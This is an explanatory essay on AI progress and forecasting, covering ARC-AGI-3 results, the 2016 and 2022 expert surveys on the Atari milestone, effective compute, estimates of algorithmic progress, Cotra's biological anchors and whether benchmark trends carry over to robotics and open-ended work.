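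The best language models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public who played the games.

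Astra's lead over humans depends on the baseline, and it would be smaller against the best players than against the median. ARC Prize originally compared models with the second-best human on each level. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under such a strict standard, one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. Between requests, ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. A provider's own harness can also preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed a threefold improvement in GPT-5.6's score to these two features. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for later models.

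| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. People remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so the provider's harness is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, though the standard harness is better for comparing models with each other.

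Part of the earlier gap between models and people may have come from how the games look. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games with logic similar to that of five ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which predates the jump in scores, cleared every level. It averaged 29 steps per level versus 47 for people, although the medians were nearly equal at 24 and 23. Some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, so the text versions may have been easier in other ways too.

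These action counts exclude the model's pretraining and any reinforcement learning on other games, just as the human counts exclude the players' previous experience. The ARC-AGI-3 games are also deterministic and wait for the player to move, whereas Atari games require quick reactions. A model that solves an ARC-AGI-3 level in 30 actions might not be able to learn Breakout in a few hundred.

Astra took fewer actions but still cost more than a person. Its 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Much cheaper systems exist, but they score lower. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.6%, using an open-source system that can run offline.

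## What does the pace imply for forecasting?

In a 2016 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that a program could outscore professional testers on all Atari games by 2021, and a 50% chance by 2026. Agent57, which DeepMind announced in March 2020, reached the milestone before either date. Other forecasts use trends in compute and algorithms instead of opinions. Their dates depend on how fast the resources needed for a fixed result are falling. Including margins of error, estimates range from a halving every two months to a halving every two years.

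### The Atari forecast

Katja Grace of the forecasting project AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They estimated when 32 concrete tasks would become feasible, though each person received only some of the questions. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The Atari task was to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge".

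In *Atari early*, published the day after DeepMind's announcement, Grace (2020) considered whether Agent57 met this description. The human scores for at least 49 of the games came from a professional tester, though probably not a top player. Agent57 did not seem to use game-specific knowledge, but Grace was unsure how specialists would read that phrase.

The word "all" was harder to settle, because the console has hundreds of games and Agent57 had played 57. Bellemare and colleagues had picked 50 of those at random from 123 that met basic conditions, such as having a single-player mode. Grace therefore thought a well-resourced laboratory could handle the remaining games within a year. Researchers had spent eight years developing methods on these 57 games, so a different set might have needed different methods. Grace doubted this would add more than a year of work, and concluded that the task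 was more likely than not feasible, unless someone found a flaw in the result.

The forecast for the Atari task comes from only 39 people. Nineteen gave dates, and their median answers were five years for a 10% chance, ten years for 50% and 15 years for 90%. The other 20 gave probabilities for fixed dates. Their median was also 50% at ten years, but only 60% at 20.

Even if Agent57 counts, its early arrival doesn't show that the respondents were wrong. If their forecasts were well calibrated, about three of the 32 tasks would become feasible by the dates for which they put the chance at 10%.

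### The survey's other milestones

Alexander's June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the experts' median dates for all 32 tasks with what had happened by then. Six milestones had come earlier than the median date and six were late, so the experts showed no clear bias. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been nearly sure that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players by then, and it had not.

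Alexander counted the Atari milestone as unmet. His essay describes it as beating the "best human Atari players", a much higher standard than beating the professional testers in Grace's question. Agent57's median score of 1,933% is far below the median human record of about 4,400%. By Grace's original wording, Agent57 probably passes, which would make the tally seven early and six late.

Two other milestones concerned the speed of learning. The first was to beat novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of training, and the median forecast for it was 2021. If that means 20 minutes of play, it allows 72,000 frames, less than a fifth of the Atari 100k budget. The second was to beat the best Go players after training on about 50,000 games, roughly as many as those players have played, and the median forecast was mid-2024. AlphaGo Zero's short run and KataGo both used more than 80 times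 as many games. AI had reached neither milestone by June 2023. The respondents may have underestimated what an agent could achieve with unlimited practice and overestimated how quickly it would learn, although two tasks are too few to be sure.

Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording, and the forecasts were much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than the new medians and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the experts' 90% ranges. Some had happened before the survey. For example, AI had won at poker in 2019, but the new median was 2027. The new median for Atari was also 2027, seven years after Agent57.

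Alexander suspects that many respondents name a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current date. The typical forecast moved back by three years between the two surveys, which were six years apart. The good results from 2016 may therefore be partly luck, since "five to ten years" was about right for many tasks then.

### Effective compute

Trend-based forecasts need a way to combine the effects of larger training runs and better algorithms. The usual measure is effective compute. Hernandez and Brown define the effective compute of a 2018 system as the amount of computation a developer would need to match it by scaling up 2012 methods. The developer may use a larger network, more data and some tuning, but no new ideas.

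By 2018, the best image-recognition network needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. (The 44-fold saving came a year later.) Each operation therefore achieved as much as 25 had in 2012. The largest training runs had also grown 300,000-fold, which gives:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

Hernandez and Brown further divide the growth in compute into faster hardware and higher spending. If hardware performance doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law, the total breaks down as follows:

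| Source of growth, 2012–2018 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Faster hardware | 8 | 3.0 |
| More spending and more chips running in parallel | 37,500 | 15.2 |
| Better algorithms | 25 | 4.6 |
| **Effective compute** | **7.5 million** | **22.8** |

Two-thirds of the doublings came from spending more and running more chips at once. Anyone who projects the same overall growth rate assumes that budgets will keep multiplying.

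### When the factors do not multiply

The calculation is valid only if the saving applies to the systems that used the extra compute. The 25-fold saving was measured in image recognition, while the largest run in the data trained a system to play Go. Hernandez and Brown argue that 25 is probably too low for such systems, partly because efficiency rose faster in machine translation. They acknowledge that this part of their paper is more speculative than the rest.

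A saving can also depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models of two types, transformers and the older LSTMs. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Extending the trend to the largest runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. Multiplying the growth in compute by a small experiment's saving would therefore understate the gain, while a small laboratory would save less than a large run does.

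Savings from separate improvements may overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured several changes one at a time, and multiplying those savings gave a 21.7-fold total. When they made all the changes together, the saving was only 7.9-fold.

In reinforcement learning, it is a mistake to multiply growth in compute by a saving in samples, because an agent that saves samples by doing more computation gains no effective compute. BBF roughly matched DQN with 500 times fewer frames, but it reused them heavily in a much larger network, so its total compute probably did not fall.

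Some results also have no equivalent under the old methods. DQN explores with random button presses, which almost never earn a first reward in Montezuma's Revenge. Scaling DQN up until it succeeds could take an astronomical amount of compute, and Hernandez and Brown warn that an estimate of that amount may mean little. They recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead.

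### Rates of progress in other fields

Dorner found that the number of samples needed to match DQN's median Atari score halved about every 11 months. Researchers have estimated similar rates for the compute needed in other fields, mostly by fitting a formula to results from many published systems.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used 124 image-recognition models to fit a formula that predicts accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the year. They attribute the effect of the year, with the other two held fixed, to better algorithms. They found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months. Better algorithms had no detectable effect on how much data a model needed, so there is no clear drop in vision like the drop in samples needed on Atari.

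In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how quickly the required network size and amount of text each fell. Compute is proportional to size times text, so the two savings multiply. If each requirement halved every 16 months, for example, compute would halve every eight, which is close to their estimate for compute.

| Field | Resource | Halving time (months) | Range (months) |
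|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, DQN's score (Dorner) | Samples | 11 | 8–12, across fitting methods |
| Simulated robots, joint readings (Dorner) | Samples | 11 | 5–24, across tasks |
| Simulated robots, images (Dorner) | Samples | 5 | 4–9, across tasks |
| Image recognition (Hernandez and Brown) | Compute | 16 | – |
| Image recognition (Erdil and Besiroglu) | Compute | 9 | 4–25, 95% interval |
| Language models (Ho and colleagues) | Compute | 8 | 5–14, 95% interval |

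The central estimates look similar, but the ranges are wide and not directly comparable. Dorner's ranges reflect variation between tasks or fitting methods, while the intervals for vision and language reflect statistical uncertainty about one rate. Over ten years, a halving time of 25 months gives a 28-fold saving, and one of four months gives a billionfold saving.

The choice of target adds further uncertainty. Hernandez and Brown got nearly the same rate for two accuracy levels, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the same method could give rates about ten times apart for very easy and very hard targets. An old network might never reach a hard target, but it can reach an easy one with a little more compute, so new algorithms seem to contribute little there.

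### Newer estimates

Most recent estimates for language models show faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of ability and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of four to eight each year, depending on the model family and the measure, or a halving every four to six months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, or a halving every 3.6 months, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. It also lists a much wider interval for the 2024 language-model estimate, based on updated data: 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, or a halving every 2 to 21 months.

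*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also from February 2026, lists three other estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. These estimates are close, but they could share a bias, because studies of published models give distorted results if developers with more compute also tend to have better or worse algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could cut the measured progress in language models by a factor of about ten.

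The cause of the progress matters as much for a forecast as its speed. Epoch AI attributes much of the gain to better training data rather than to new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues trace most of it to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between network size and the amount of text, both of which bring greater benefits at larger scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold saving that the researchers could explain. The figure relies on a long extrapolation, since their experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the largest runs of 2023 were far bigger.

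If they are right, much of what looks like steady invention came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, and measured algorithmic progress would slow if compute stopped growing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* supports this view, reporting that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test.

### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy used trends like these to forecast transformative AI, roughly meaning AI that can do everything as well as people. The method, known as biological anchors, uses the human brain as a guide to how large such a system would have to be. Its main version works as follows:

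1. Estimate how many operations per second a network would need to match the brain, and how many weights it would have.
2. Use a scaling law to estimate how many samples a network of that size needs.
3. Choose an effective horizon length. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* defines this as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse.
4. Multiply these to get the training compute.
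5. Forecast how much compute a developer could afford each year, given chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress. The forecast date is the year in which the affordable amount reaches the requirement.

The compute formula is:

training compute = operations per second × horizon in seconds × samples

Suppose a network performs 10^15 operations per second of experience and needs 10^13 samples. Training takes 10^28 FLOP if the horizon is one second and about 3 × 10^35 FLOP, or 25 doublings more, if it is one year. If effective compute doubled every year, the choice of horizon alone would move the forecast date by 25 years.

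Cotra gave weight to short, medium and long horizons, and considered other anchors, such as the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32. The median date for transformative AI was 2052. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, which explains the method to general readers, calls it the best available way to estimate such dates but cautions that it has little history compared with, say, climate modelling.

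### Testing the assumptions with reinforcement learning

The forecast is extremely sensitive to the exponent that links network size to compute. If the most efficient network size grows as compute to the power *e*, a network a million times larger needs 10^(6/*e*) times as much compute, or 10^12 times as much when *e* is 0.5. In experiments on StarPilot, Dota 2 and handwritten digits, Hilton and colleagues measured exponents from about 0.4 to 0.8, which give factors from 10^15 down to 3 × 10^7. They think careful measurement might give 0.5 everywhere.

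The training needed at a given size also differed by a factor of about 2,000 between Dota 2 and the digits. Earlier work on generative models found a factor of only about 20 between small images and text. Brain size alone therefore cannot determine the compute requirement, even if the exponent is the same for every task.

Cotra assumed that data needs rise in proportion to the effective horizon. In the digit experiment, that held only for long horizons, where the fixed part of the requirement no longer mattered. It's unclear whether realistic tasks ever have horizons that long. Cotra's definition also covers noise and rare rewards, which the experiment left out. These could change the scaling exponent as well as the total amount of data needed.

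Human learning suggests that much lower sample requirements are possible. Hilton and colleagues roughly estimate that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of Dota 2 to play as well as an extremely large network after 5 billion steps, so the person would be 100 to 1,000 times more sample-efficient. They expect a smaller gap for networks that have already learned useful features from other data.

Pretraining may weaken the horizon argument further. A language model first learns to predict text, where the horizon is very short because it gets feedback on every token, and then trains on longer tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took less than 4% as much compute as its pretraining. If a system can learn most of what it needs from immediate feedback, multiplying all its samples by a long horizon greatly overstates the compute required.

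In 2022, Cotra moved the median to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, argues that the premises held up very well but that the original date was about twenty years too late. That judgment compares the report with newer expectations, so it's weaker evidence than a resolved forecast like the one on Atari.

Epoch AI attributes much of the error to underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that the compute requirement would halve every two to three years, and this rate affects the forecast date more than most of the biological assumptions do. Halving every two and a half years reduces the requirement 16-fold over a decade, while halving every eight months reduces it 33,000-fold.

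### The case that milestones warn of wide access

One view of these trends is that a first success takes a lot of compute or data, and that others can soon repeat it with much less. OpenAI's Rerun surpassed OpenAI Five with a fifth of the compute, KataGo surpassed ELF with a fiftieth of the GPU time, and MEME matched Agent57's result with one two-hundredth of the frames. The pattern extends beyond games. According to Hernandez and Brown, the transformer matched an earlier translation system with 61 times less compute three years later. In a public competition, the price of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year because of better methods, cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips.

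Suppose a training run costs $100 million. Reducing that to $100,000 takes about ten halvings. Better algorithms alone would take 13 years to do this at Hernandez and Brown's rate of one halving every 16 months, under seven years at Ho and colleagues' rate of one every eight months, and about three years at Epoch AI's best guess. Cheaper chips would shorten all three times. A government worried about who could train a dangerous system would then have a rough idea of how long it has, after the first one appears, before many others could afford to train one, though the estimates differ by a factor of four.

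Catching up may be faster still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the least compute any model has used to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. One reader objected that a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive this result, because their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods and later models could easily be more efficient.

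The objection is fair if the aim is to measure progress in the best methods. But the faster rate may be the right one for forecasting access, because first successes are often wasteful. Agent57 was a first success, and its designers had little reason to save frames.

Repeating a result with less compute depends on what the first developer makes available. KataGo's developer could read the AlphaZero papers. Small language models often learn from the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, and distillation does not let a developer go beyond the best existing system. A company that publishes nothing and restricts access to its model could delay imitators.

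### The case that benchmark trends do not transfer

Others would argue that these trends mainly reflect many capable people working on a convenient problem. Researchers choose benchmarks on which they can make progress, tune their systems to them and stop reporting results on those where scores don't improve. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that all their measurements come from tasks with heavy investment and large known gains. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey of algorithms across computing in which about half of the families had improved little or not at all.

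Angry Birds suggests that progress on a task depends partly on how much attention researchers give it. Experts in both surveys expected it to be among the first tasks AI would master, but AI had still not done so by June 2023. The game is simple and has a clear score, which should suit reinforcement learning, so the most likely explanation is that no major laboratory had seriously tried. AI had also not yet mastered the physical tasks in the survey, including folding laundry and assembling Lego.

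Simulators make a large difference too. MEME's 390 million frames take about eight hours to generate because over a hundred copies of each game run at once and faster than real time, whereas a single copy at the console's normal speed would need 75 days. A physical robot cannot run faster than real time, and it wears out, breaks things and needs someone to reset the task. Agent57's 78 billion frames would take one robot 41 years. Collecting two hours of experience, as in Atari 100k, is practical on a robot, but with that little experience agents reach human level only when scores are averaged over a set of relatively easy games.

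Trends in the compute or samples needed to reach a fixed score are no guide to progress on open-ended tasks for which nobody can define a score. An Atari game calculates a score at every moment, but the quality of a research plan or a business decision may not be clear for months, and people may disagree about it even then.

### Evidence that tells between them

If compute and sample requirements fall because general methods keep improving, they should keep falling after researchers lose interest in a benchmark. The record on Atari is mixed. Dorner found that the number of frames needed to match DQN's score did not fall further between 2018 and August 2020. Progress resumed among researchers working on Atari 100k, and by 2023 BBF needed 500 times fewer frames than DQN. No later agent appears to have improved on MEME's frame total for all 57 games. Requirements fell where researchers were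 trying to reduce them, so attention seems to affect at least how quickly anyone demonstrates a reduction.

Tests on tasks that the designers did not use during development are clearer evidence of general improvement. Tuning to particular games can't explain why most of BBF's components helped even more on 29 additional Atari games than on the 26 in the benchmark, or how DreamerV3 could use the same settings on more than 150 tasks.

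The results of recent language models are even harder to reconcile with poor transfer. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, rose from below 1% to nearly 100% between March and September 2026. However, the benchmark received a lot of attention, and its games take little compute to simulate.

Software engineering is closer to open-ended work than games are. The research organization METR estimates how long a task can be, in hours of expert work, for a model to complete it about half the time. That length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. A METR researcher writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts for the end of 2026 looked much too conservative within about a month. Progress in software engineering, where automatic tests can check much of the work, has therefore been at least as fast as the benchmark trends suggested.

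The evidence for robots is limited. Gato learned a new stacking task from under three hours of demonstrations, but that is one task on a familiar arm. Forecasters lack a series like Dorner's for physical machines, in which several laboratories report each year how many robot-hours they need to reach a fixed success rate on the same task. Drawing the tasks at random, as Bellemare and colleagues did with their 50 games, would reduce the bias towards problems where methods are already making progress. If the robot-hours needed fell about as fast as Atari frames did, the trends could support forecasts about physical work. If they fell only on the tasks that laboratories had chosen to promote, the sceptics would have the better argument.
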